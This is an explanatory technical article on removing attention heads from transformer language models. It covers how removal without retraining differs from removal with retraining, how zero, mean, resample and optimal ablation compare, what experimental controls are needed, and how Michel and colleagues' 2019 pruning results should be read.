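# Pruning attention heads with and without retraining: what each result shows about what the heads do

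## Attention heads and the two questions pruning can answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector of numbers for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which several attention heads run in parallel, and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. The smaller standard version of BERT, an English-language model from 2018, has 144 heads. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 1,024.

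Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Two papers found that a large share of attention heads could be removed with little loss in performance. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested the pruned networks without further training, while *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) continued training them. The two results show different things, although readers often take both to mean that the removed heads had been doing nothing important. If a network does well immediately after losing a head, it could already work without that head. If it was trained further before being tested, it may have learned to work without the head during that training.

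### What a head computes

Each token position $i$ has a vector $x_i$. Each head and each feed-forward block adds its output to $x_i$, and later layers take the running sum, called the residual stream, as input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and gave the formulas for a head. A head works in four steps.

1. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
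2. For position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ open to it, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In a model that writes text from left to right, only position $i$ and earlier ones are open.
3. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1.
4. The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and a last matrix, the output projection, turns $r_i$ into a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream.

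In an attention head, the queries and keys determine which tokens information comes from, while the values and output projection determine what information the head moves and in what form. The original transformer used 512-dimensional vectors and eight heads per layer, each with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the output projection as one large matrix for the whole layer: stack the results of all heads into one long vector, then multiply. In that form it is hard to see what a single head contributes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the large matrix into one block of columns per head, $W_O = [W_O^1, W_O^2, \dots]$, and multiplied out:

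$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h r^h$$

So a layer's attention output is a plain sum with one term per head. To remove heads, put a number $m_h$ in front of each term:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h m_h \, W_O^h r^h, \qquad m_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

The mask $m$ is the list of all the $m_h$ in the network. Setting every entry to 1 gives the original network, and setting an entry to 0 removes that head's term. The other terms in the same layer stay the same, because all heads in a layer compute from the same input and nothing rescales the sum afterwards. Later layers receive a residual stream without the removed term, so their outputs can change even though their weights have not.

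Code does this in more than one way. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) sets a head's vector to zero before the stacking step, which has the same effect because a block of the matrix times zero is zero. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) deletes the head's query, key and value weights, along with its columns of the output projection. The network then computes the same function as with the mask entry at 0, but with less computation. In models such as Llama-3.1, where several heads share one set of keys and values, an experimenter can delete the shared weights only when removing the whole group. The mask can still remove a single head because it acts on each head's own output.

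### The scores

Whether a removal "costs little" depends on what the experimenter measures. Five measures come up repeatedly.

- Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It is never above zero, and higher is better.
- Loss, for a language model, is the average log-probability with its sign flipped. Training lowers it.
- Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 8 the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.
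- BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. The original transformer reached 28.4 from English to German.
- GLUE accuracy is the share of correct answers on GLUE, a collection of English sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. (A few of its tasks use other measures.)

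Removing heads can leave one of these measures unchanged but make the model worse in another way. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, showed that common pruning methods can preserve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration, the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing heads that looked redundant on a standard collection of Wikipedia text left language models' perplexity on that text as good as before or better, but the models reproduced far fewer of the sequences they had memorised.

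### Five experiments called pruning

Researchers use the word "pruning" for at least five procedures, which differ in the weights they start from and in what they train afterwards. Let $w$ be the weights at the end of ordinary training.

| Experiment | Starting weights | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and test | $w$ | nothing |
| Train only the mask | $w$ | the mask |
| Remove and continue training | $w$ | the remaining weights |
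| Remove, reset, train | weights from earlier in training | the remaining weights |
| Train a small model from scratch | random weights | all weights of the small model |

The following two papers both use the term "head pruning" but for different experiments, so the term alone doesn't tell a reader whether the model was trained further after heads were removed. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* switches off single heads and tests the model on 500 mathematics problems with no training in between. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* deletes heads partway through pretraining and then continues pretraining.

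When only the mask is trained, the experimenter uses an optimiser to search for a good one, because a network with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ possible masks, far too many to test one by one. The weights stay at $w$, as in remove-and-test, but choosing a mask is already a way of fitting the network to data. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that zeroing the right individual weights of a large random transformer can, with high probability, make it approximate any given smaller one whose weights are not too big. A mask over whole heads has far fewer possible settings, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that selection alone can build a function that training did not produce.

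Some methods train the mask and the weights together. Voita and colleagues did this, starting from an already trained model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes learned pruning during training as a more efficient refinement of head ablation (another name for remove-and-test). This is a fair description of how the method finds its mask, but it is misleading about the result, because training also changes the weights and the surviving heads therefore differ from those in the original model.

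*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) provides notation that makes the difference between continuing and resetting clear. If the original training took $T$ epochs (passes through the data) and retraining lasts $t$ epochs, continuing starts from the final weights $W_T$, while resetting returns the surviving weights to $W_{T-t}$, their values $t$ epochs before the end. Resetting then repeats the last $t$ epochs of training without the pruned parts. This method comes from work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a network contains, early in training, small subnetworks able to reach full accuracy on their own. Resetting tests what a subnetwork can learn, and the final weights affect the result only through the choice of what to prune.

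Training from scratch serves mainly as a control. The experimenter builds a model with the same shape as the pruned one but random weights, then trains it. If it does as well as the pruned model, the pruned model's score doesn't depend on the particular weights it inherited. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) reported this outcome for every leading method it examined that removes whole structures rather than single weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, found that for language models the outcome depends on how much training the scratch model gets. One of their pruned models kept 20 of the 32 heads in each layer and just under half of the feed-forward units, and had a perplexity of 7.97 after retraining on 50 billion tokens. A model of the same shape trained from scratch reached only 11.34 on those 50 billion tokens, and 8.82 when it was also trained on the 200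 billion tokens used to train the parent.

### Two costs

Let $L(w, m)$ be the loss of the network with weights $w$ and mask $m$ on some fixed set of data, and write $\mathbf{1}$ for the mask with all heads on. The fixed-weight cost of a removal is

$$C_{\text{fixed}}(m) = L(w, m) - L(w, \mathbf{1})$$

and the retrained cost is

$$C_{\text{retrained}}(m) = L(w', m) - L(w, \mathbf{1}),$$

where $w'$ are the weights that training reaches when it starts from $w$ with the mask $m$ in place. The fixed-weight cost tells how much worse this network does without these heads, everything else being as it was. The retrained cost tells how much worse a network does that has had the chance to adapt.

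On the training loss there is a fixed order between them. Retraining starts at $w$, where the loss is $L(w, m)$. If training never makes the loss worse, it ends with $L(w', m) \le L(w, m)$, and taking $L(w, \mathbf{1})$ from both sides gives

$$C_{\text{retrained}}(m) \le C_{\text{fixed}}(m).$$

Real training sometimes temporarily increases the loss. An experimenter can enforce the condition by saving the weights at intervals during training, starting at step zero, and keeping the set with the lowest loss.

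If removing a set of heads at fixed weights raises the loss by no more than some tolerance, say 0.01, then removing the same set and retraining also keeps the rise within that tolerance. So if 40 heads can be removed without retraining, at least 40 can be removed with it. The reverse does not hold, and published claims most often go wrong by assuming it does. A paper that removes 100 heads and retrains to full performance has not shown that the original network could lose those 100, or even ten of them, within the tolerance. If the loss is still well above its original level after retraining, it was at least that high before retraining, so the heads were contributing to the original network. These inferences apply only to results for the same mask, so they cannot settle a comparison between one paper's fixed-weight result and another's retrained result on different heads.

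### An invented example

A toy network with made-up numbers has two heads. Head A reads a quantity $x_1$ from the input and adds $6x_1$ to the output. Head B reads $x_2$ and adds $4x_2$. The correct answer is always $6x_1 + 4x_2$, so the full network has no error. Both quantities have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The loss is the mean squared error.

Switching off head B removes $4x_2$ from the output, so the loss is the average of $(4x_2)^2$, which is 16 whatever the correlation $\rho$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Retraining only head A's multiplier then changes it from 6 to $6 + 4\rho$, which makes the best use of $x_1$ as a substitute for $x_2$ and leaves a loss of $16(1 - \rho^2)$.

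| Correlation $\rho$ | Fixed-weight cost | Head A's multiplier after retraining | Retrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 9.6 | 3.04 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 9.96 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, head B supplies $4x_2$ before it is removed, and removing it without retraining makes the network perform much worse. The increase in loss after retraining ranges from 16 down to 0 because it depends on what head A can learn to do instead. The 0 in the last row therefore doesn't show that head B contributed nothing before it was removed.

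The best head to remove can also depend on whether the model is retrained. Suppose a third head, C, supplies $3x_3$, with $x_3$ unrelated to the rest. Removing C raises the loss by 9, with or without retraining. At fixed weights, that is the smallest increase among the three heads. With retraining and $\rho = 0.9$, removing B raises the loss less, by 3.04.

Pruning researchers met this disagreement long before transformers. Optimal Brain Damage, a method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990, scores each weight by the estimated rise in loss when that weight alone disappears. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, proposed Optimal Brain Surgeon, which, as *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains, estimates the rise when the remaining weights shift at the same time to compensate. Both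 use the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a weight $w_k$ in a network at a minimum of its loss, the scores are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2 \quad \text{(Damage)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \frac{w_k^2}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}} \quad \text{(Surgeon)}.$$

*The LLM Surgeon* (2023) derives both scores from one general formula, with a related matrix in place of the Hessian. The Surgeon score is never the larger of the two, which matches the inequality between the costs. For head B in the toy network, the formulas give exactly 16 and $16(1 - \rho^2)$. *S³* (2026) extends the scores to whole blocks of weights, including heads. Hassibi and Stork complained that the older method often removes the wrong weights, which is a fair complaint if the goal is a small network whose remaining weights will be adjusted. The fixed-weight cost is still the relevant one for finding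 out what the trained network uses, because the Surgeon score also depends on how well the remaining weights can compensate.

### Where the inequality fails

Retraining lowers the training loss on the training data, but papers mostly report BLEU, accuracy or perplexity on held-out data, and these can get worse during retraining. The network may overfit or lose abilities that the retraining data does not exercise. Xu and colleagues warn that the learning rate after pruning needs careful choice to prevent this kind of forgetting, and they tried five values, from 0.00001 to 0.001, for each experiment. With a badly chosen rate, a removal can look more harmful after retraining than before it.

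The argument fails for resetting because training no longer starts from $w$, so a network sent back to earlier weights may not get down to $L(w, m)$ again. In practice, resetting often works very well. Renda and colleagues found that it beat ordinary fine-tuning on image classifiers and a translation network. But they showed this only for those networks, so whether the loss after resetting and retraining is lower than $L(w, m)$ has to be measured. The same is true of models trained from scratch.

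The last failure is in the baseline. The retrained cost compares a pruned network that has had extra training with a full network that has not, so it can be negative. Renda and colleagues saw this with a variant that retrains from the final weights at the earlier, higher learning rates. Lightly pruned networks typically ended up more accurate than the unpruned original. The extra training may account for the whole gain, so this result does not show that the missing parts had been doing harm. A fairer comparison trains the full network further by the same amount, to weights $w''$, and reports $L(w', m) - L(w'', \mathbf{1})$. This matched cost can be higher or lower than the fixed-weight cost. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the full model starts at a loss of 2.00, that removing some heads raises it to 2.10, and that retraining brings it down to 2.05. The fixed-weight cost is 0.10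 and the retrained cost is 0.05. If the full model reaches 1.90 with the same extra training, the matched cost is 0.15.

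## How to remove a head from a trained model and measure the effect

Measuring how much performance drops when heads are removed and the weights stay fixed takes two runs of the model on the same data, one with every head on and one with the mask in place. Small choices in the code can change which heads look important. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The main task was copying. Each prompt gave four common words and a full stop, then repeated the first three words, and the correct next token was the fourth.

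### Where to cut

In GPT-2 small each head's result $r^h$ has 64 numbers, so the output projection takes in a stack of 768 numbers and returns another 768. Before the projection, the first 64 numbers belong to the first head alone. After it, the first 64 numbers are

$$u_{1:64} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \left(W_O^h r^h\right)_{1:64},$$

a sum over all twelve heads. Setting these to zero removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves the other 704 numbers of the first head's contribution in place. The program gives no error, because the vector has the same length before and after the projection.

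This mistake is easy to make because the attention module in standard software returns its output after the projection. Huang found it in existing code and compared its measured effect with that of the correct cut for each head. Across 144 heads, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five.

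The correct way to remove a head is to zero its slice of the projection's input. In PyTorch, the usual software, this means using a "pre-hook" on the projection (code that runs just before it) instead of a hook on the whole attention module. Huang's code includes two tests worth copying. One checks that the pre-hook zeroes only the requested slice, and the other checks that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes the slice's width from the projection's input width and the number of heads, which avoids hard-coding a number that may be wrong for another model.

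That paper zeroes the slice at every token position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do not ablate the first position, which holds the same padding token in every sequence, so a head's output there is the same for every input. They treat that constant output as part of the architecture, since later heads may attend to the first position when no other token stands out.

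### What to measure

Huang's second task was addition of two numbers from 1 to 20. The intact model got 0.0% of 200 sums right and 99.5% of 200 copying prompts. Accuracy on the sums therefore cannot fall when a head is removed. Accuracy on copying can fall, but a removal that cuts the probability of the correct word from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves it unchanged, because that word is still the most probable. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in both cases. It averaged −7.44 nats on the sums and −0.83 nats on copying. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

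The experimenter also has to choose what to compare the output with. Huang used the correct answer. Li and Janson used the intact model's own predictions, and measured the distance from them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p$ is the intact model's probability for each next token $y$ and $q$ is the probability after the removal. The divergence is never negative. If a head raises the log-probability of the correct answer on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, removing it has an average effect of zero on the correct answer, while the divergence is clearly positive. Li and Janson also point out that the divergence needs fewer samples, because each prompt supplies a whole distribution instead of one correct token. For a claim about how well the model does a task, the correct answer is still the natural reference.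 The divergence suits a claim about whether the head affects what the model does at all.

### Controls

Some heads would rank highest even if the measurements were pure noise, so Huang split the copying prompts into two halves before measuring anything, ranked all 144 heads on the first half, and measured the top five on the second. Huang compared these five with two control groups, each made up of 1,000 draws of five heads. The draws in one group came from all heads in the model. Those in the other came from the same layers as the selected five but excluded those five.

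| Heads removed | Mean fall in log-probability, second half | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Five random heads, same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of the 1,000 draws in either group reached 0.412. With the usual correction, which adds one to both counts, $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used only five random orderings of heads as its reference band, and five draws can never give a $p$ below 1/6 by this formula. Its random orderings also ignored layers. Matching on layers is important here because four of Huang's five heads sit in the first two layers, and damage there passes through the rest of the network. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*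 (2025) handled layers more directly, by removing random heads from one chosen layer at a time.

The 0.412 nats is an average over five separate removals. Huang also built the control groups from single-head effects, so the experiment never removed five heads at once. This kept it short (199 seconds on a laptop without a graphics card), but single removals cannot reveal heads that compensate for each other, which a later section covers. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) measured all 31 combinations of each selected set of five heads.

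Removing a head can do more damage to copying than removing either control group simply because the model needs that head for every task. To test for this, Huang subtracted the effect on the sums from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with $p = 0.078$. A single larger run, planned in advance with 500 examples per task, gave 0.056 nats and $p = 0.274$, so the evidence that these heads matter especially for copying got weaker with more data. (On DistilGPT2 the same test gave 0.492 nats and $p = 0.001$.) The first run's figures imply that removing the selected heads also increased the loss on the sums by about 0.27 nats. Accuracy would not have shown that damage, because the model already got every sum wrong, and the heads could have appeared to matter only for copying.

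Comparing with one other task is a weak test of specificity. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses a stricter test, subtracting the largest damage to any other task family. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks on five models. For each task, it identified the heads and feed-forward blocks that scored as most important, then removed either that set or another task's. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, although for most tasks it did far more harm than removing the same number and type of components at random. This result is partly about feed-forward blocks, which made up over 90% of the sets in the two Gemma models. With a second scoring method, which chose fewer of these blocks, the gap was 5.4 points.

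Removing heads sometimes breaks the model. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed heads associated with trivia questions in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its scores on three mathematics competitions and a science test all fell to 0.00. These scores are not evidence that the trivia heads do mathematics, because the removal broke the whole model.

### What to put in the head's place

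Zero is only one possible replacement for a head's output, and it is not a neutral one. Park and colleagues split the output on input $x$ into an average and a deviation from it,

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Only $\delta(x)$ depends on the input. Later layers were trained with $\mu$ always present, so removing it can harm them even if the head's output is the same for every input. In GPT-2, part of $\mu$ comes directly from the weights. Each value vector includes a fixed bias, and because the attention weights add up to 1, this bias passes through the head unchanged, whichever tokens the head attends to.

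Four replacements are common:

- Zero ablation puts in 0, which removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$.
- Mean ablation puts in $\mu$, which removes only $\delta(x)$.
- Resample ablation puts in $a(x')$, the head's output on an unrelated input $x'$.
- Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, puts in the constant that gives the lowest loss.

All four remove everything the head computed about $x$, but they can increase the network's error by very different amounts. In the toy network of the previous section, head B adds $4x_2$ to the output. Suppose that in a second version it adds $4x_2 + 5$, and that the correct answer also includes the 5.

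| Replacement for head B's output | Cost when it adds $4x_2$ | Cost when it adds $4x_2 + 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16 | 41 |
| Mean | 16 | 16 |
| Value from another input | 32 | 32 |
| Best constant | 16 | 16 |

Zero ablation increases the error by 25 more in the second version because it also removes the constant 5. Resampling increases the error twice as much as mean ablation does because it removes one random quantity and adds another of the same size.

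Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm done by the replacement value "spoofing". In their example, a classifier relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experimenter replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with certainty, and the loss is infinite.

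Spoofing can also come from combinations of values that never occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two points on a circle of radius $r$, one at the far right and one at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the right point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a new point outside the circle, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, although each coordinate came from a real point. Similarly, a resampled head output comes from a real input, but the model combines it with outputs from a different input. Grant and colleagues consider such a shift harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore its direction, and harmful if it activates pathways that normal inputs leave inactive. They demonstrated the shift for three other interventions, but not for head removal.

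Li and Janson don't think it is useful to require that an intervention keep the network's internal state within its normal range, because activations depend on each other so tightly that almost any change to one component produces a state the model has never been in. They care more about how much of the measured damage comes from the replacement value, which they estimate with optimal ablation. This method replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can't do less damage than the best one. Neither can resample ablation, which draws the replacement at random, independently of the input, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants. Any extra damage under these methods is spoofing, meaning that it comes from the replacement value.

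They measured this for the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". As a reference, they also replaced each output with the value it takes when the same sentence has different names. This keeps most of the context intact but requires designing matching sentences for every task.

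| Replacement | Mean cost (divergence, nats) | Rank correlation with the different-names method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Value from the same sentence with different names | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero. Nearly nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore damage that a fixed vector could prevent. But the constant was fitted to these prompts, which are similar in form. If a head contributes the same signal to every prompt (that a name comes next, for instance), the constant can supply that signal. Low damage under optimal ablation therefore means that the model does not need the head to tell these prompts apart, though it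 may still need what the head adds to all of them. Mean ablation has the same limitation when the mean comes from the task's own prompts.

Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own value, and substituting it would remove no information. They therefore use a single mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

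More recent comparisons mostly find that replacing activations with zeros or with their means gives similar results when only a small set of components is removed. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the methods agree when average activations are close to zero. Testing single units rather than heads, it found correlations of at least 0.988 between the two methods in five model families with averages near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from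 zero.

This complicates the copying result, because Huang used GPT-2 and only zero ablation. The 0.412 nats may include damage from removing the heads' average outputs, which Huang acknowledges as a limitation. Huang also zeroed the random heads, so zeroing alone does not explain the gap between them and the selected heads. But the selected heads may have larger average outputs, and running mean ablation would help test this.

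The choice of replacement may matter more when the experimenter keeps a few components and replaces all the others, because the damage from so many replacements can add up. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, replaced the others with zeros in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Eight components, each a single feed-forward unit or one number in a head's output, were enough to produce the original token when all the others at that token position were zeroed, but eight random components never were. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that scores from this kind of test varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. It also notes that a good score can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

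Park and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation for a somewhat doubtful reason. In a pilot, mean ablation of five "reasoning heads" and of five comparison heads lowered a mathematics score by the same amount, from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that mean ablation did not discriminate well between the groups, partly because they could not build a good reference set for such varied prompts. That may be right, but the two groups may also matter equally, in which case the equal drops would be no reason to reject mean ablation. They are suitably cautious in interpreting the zero-ablation results, claiming only that a large drop shows that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal.

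### Repairs that stop short of retraining

Replacing a head by a constant $c$ is the same as deleting it and adding a constant to the layer's output:

$$\sum_{h' \neq h} W_O^{h'} r^{h'} + W_O^h c.$$

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves the general version for single units, where the extra term becomes part of the next layer's bias. So mean ablation is zero ablation plus a repair, and the repaired network can be just as small. (This needs one constant for all positions. A separate mean for each position does not fit into a single bias.) Asiaee also derives an approximate formula for the best constant,

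$$c^\star = \frac{\sum_s \left(h_s a_s - g_s\right)}{\sum_s h_s},$$

where $a_s$ is the unit's output on example $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that output. If every slope is zero and every curvature the same, $c^\star$ is the mean. Otherwise the examples on which the loss curves most steeply count for more, which is one way the best constant can end up far from the mean. His experiments used feed-forward and convolutional units, so for heads the evidence is still Li and Janson's.

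Removing a head can also leave the remaining signals at the wrong size, because most transformers normalise the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 3, and the other signals add up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so normalising it to length 1 shrinks the other signals' sum to length 0.8. Without the head, that sum has length 1 after normalisation, so later layers receive the other signals 25% too large. Multiplying the normalised vector by 0.8 corrects this without restoring anything the head computed.

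Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, apply a repair of this kind to the top layers of language models. They delete the queries and keys there but keep the values and output projection, so each token passes its own value through the layer and receives nothing from other tokens. The layer then computes

$$H + \alpha\, H W_V W_O,$$

where $H$ holds the token vectors and $\alpha$ is one number per layer. They try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, starting at the top layer, and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. No weight changes. With 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B treated this way, the GSM8K score fell from 49.66 to 36.16. Four other methods that removed a quarter of the heads without retraining scored between 0.76 and 2.58.

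Liu and Liu report that pruning with the factor $\alpha$ consistently scored higher than the same pruning without it. The improvement cannot come from restoring the heads' ability to move information between tokens, because $\alpha$ does not restore it. The result also doesn't show that the model can do without these heads, since half of each head is still running. The other methods removed different heads and removed them completely, so either difference could have contributed to this method's large lead.

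Rescaling the surviving heads can let them stand in for the removed head, which a constant can't do because it is the same for every input. In the toy network with a correlation of 0.9, multiplying head A's output by 1.6 would match the result of retraining, because $x_1$ carries information about $x_2$ and head A can partly replace head B. Asiaee's framework also allows replacing a unit with a linear function of the surviving units, which can stand in for it very well. If a constant restores some of the score, part of the damage was spoofing, or the loss of something the head added to every input. If the score is restored by adjusting the surviving heads separately, this may already be a small case of recovery by training, even if the paper reports no retraining. The result is easier to interpret if the paper gives the drop in score both with and without the repair, and if the constant or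 scale factor is chosen on data not used for the final score.

### The claim a positive result supports

Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: (1) it correlates with a behaviour; (2) its output carries the relevant information; (3) intervening on it has an effect; (4) the effect is specific to the behaviour; (5) it plays a known role in a mechanism. The evidence for the five GPT-2 heads supports the third claim, because zeroing them one at a time lowers the log-probability of the right word on new copying prompts by more than removing random heads from the same layers does. The specificity results neither support nor rule out the fourth claim for this model. The evidence for the fourth claim is stronger for DistilGPT2's selected heads, but it comes from a comparison with only one other task, which the model cannot do.

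The fifth level needs a different kind of experiment, such as changing one word in the prompt and checking whether the head's output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Researchers have traced this kind of copying to two heads working in sequence. A head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses the marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Huang's three heads in the first layer could be doing the marking, or they could be doing some general processing of words that every later layer depends on. The fall of 0.412 nats is compatible with either explanation.

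## What it means when removing heads changes little

Much of the belief that attention heads are mostly dispensable comes from experiments by Michel and colleagues, who set heads' outputs to zero without retraining the model and concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". People who cite the result often omit "given the rest of the model", which matters because a head can be redundant given the others and still be one of the few that do a necessary job.

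### The 2019 experiments

Michel and colleagues used two models, the first of which was BERT, with 144 heads, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The second translated English into French and had 288 heads, 96 for each of three kinds of attention. Encoder heads move information between the English words, decoder heads move it between the French words written so far, and encoder-decoder heads move it from the English words to the French ones.

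"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first removes one head at a time from a translation model that scores 36.05 BLEU intact. Of the 96 encoder heads, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed (at $p < 0.01$), and removing 4 of those 8 raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. If no head mattered, 96 tests would still produce about one false positive, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small.

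The next experiment cut one layer down to a single head, left all other layers intact, and reported the result for the head that did best. For most layers BLEU fell only slightly, but for the last encoder-decoder layer it fell by 13.56 points.

A conference reviewer called Michel and colleagues' claim that some layers need only one head a "soundbite" result, and objected that they had used the test set to pick the best head and had cut only one layer at a time. In reply, they repeated the experiment, choosing each head on one set of news articles and testing it on another. The table gives the change in BLEU for some of the layers.

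| Layer cut to one head | Head chosen on the test data | Head chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | −1.31 | −1.96 |
| Encoder, layer 3 | +0.12 | −0.45 |
| Encoder-decoder, layer 5 | −1.55 | −2.75 |
| Encoder-decoder, layer 6 | −13.56 | −18.89 |
| Decoder, layer 5 | −0.04 | −0.66 |

The two columns also come from different test articles, so the choice of head may not explain the whole difference. The reviewer found the new results comforting and raised the paper's score. That seems right for BERT, since none of its 12 layers changed significantly under either procedure. But the check considerably weakened the claim for translation, because only half of the 18 layers could go down to one head without a significant change.

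The objection about cutting one layer at a time needs a different experiment, in which heads disappear from the whole network together. Michel and colleagues ordered all the heads by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} \right|,$$

the average steepness of the loss with respect to the head's mask entry, and removed them in steps of 10%, lowest scores first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% with no noticeable harm. That is about 58 heads in each case. Beyond these points performance fell sharply. On three other sentence tasks BERT could lose 50% or 60%.

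Ordering the heads by their single-removal effects worked less well. A reviewer asked why, since that order was based on the same score being plotted. One likely reason is noise, because the single effect was not distinguishable from zero for 88 of the 96 encoder heads, so much of the ranking was arbitrary. But even perfectly measured single effects would not have predicted the effect of removing many heads together.

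### Why single effects do not add up

The effects of removing encoder heads one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing many together. BLEU rose slightly in 71 of the 96 single removals from the encoder. The effects within each of the six layers sum to −0.40, +1.12, +0.87, +0.55, +0.18 and +0.24, for a total of +2.56. If the effects were additive, removing every encoder head would raise BLEU to 38.6, even though no English word would then receive information from another. When Michel and colleagues kept 20% of the encoder heads, BLEU was around 30.

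Some of the +2.56 may come from error in the intact model's score. All 96 differences use that score, so if it happened to be 0.03 too low, the sum would count the error 96 times. Correcting for this would still leave the predicted loss too small. The worst predicted result comes from removing 77 heads and keeping the 19 whose removal had helped most, and even then the single effects predict a loss of only 0.10 BLEU. Lowering every effect by 0.027, so that all 96 sum to zero, increases the predicted loss to about 2.2, compared with an actual loss of about 6.

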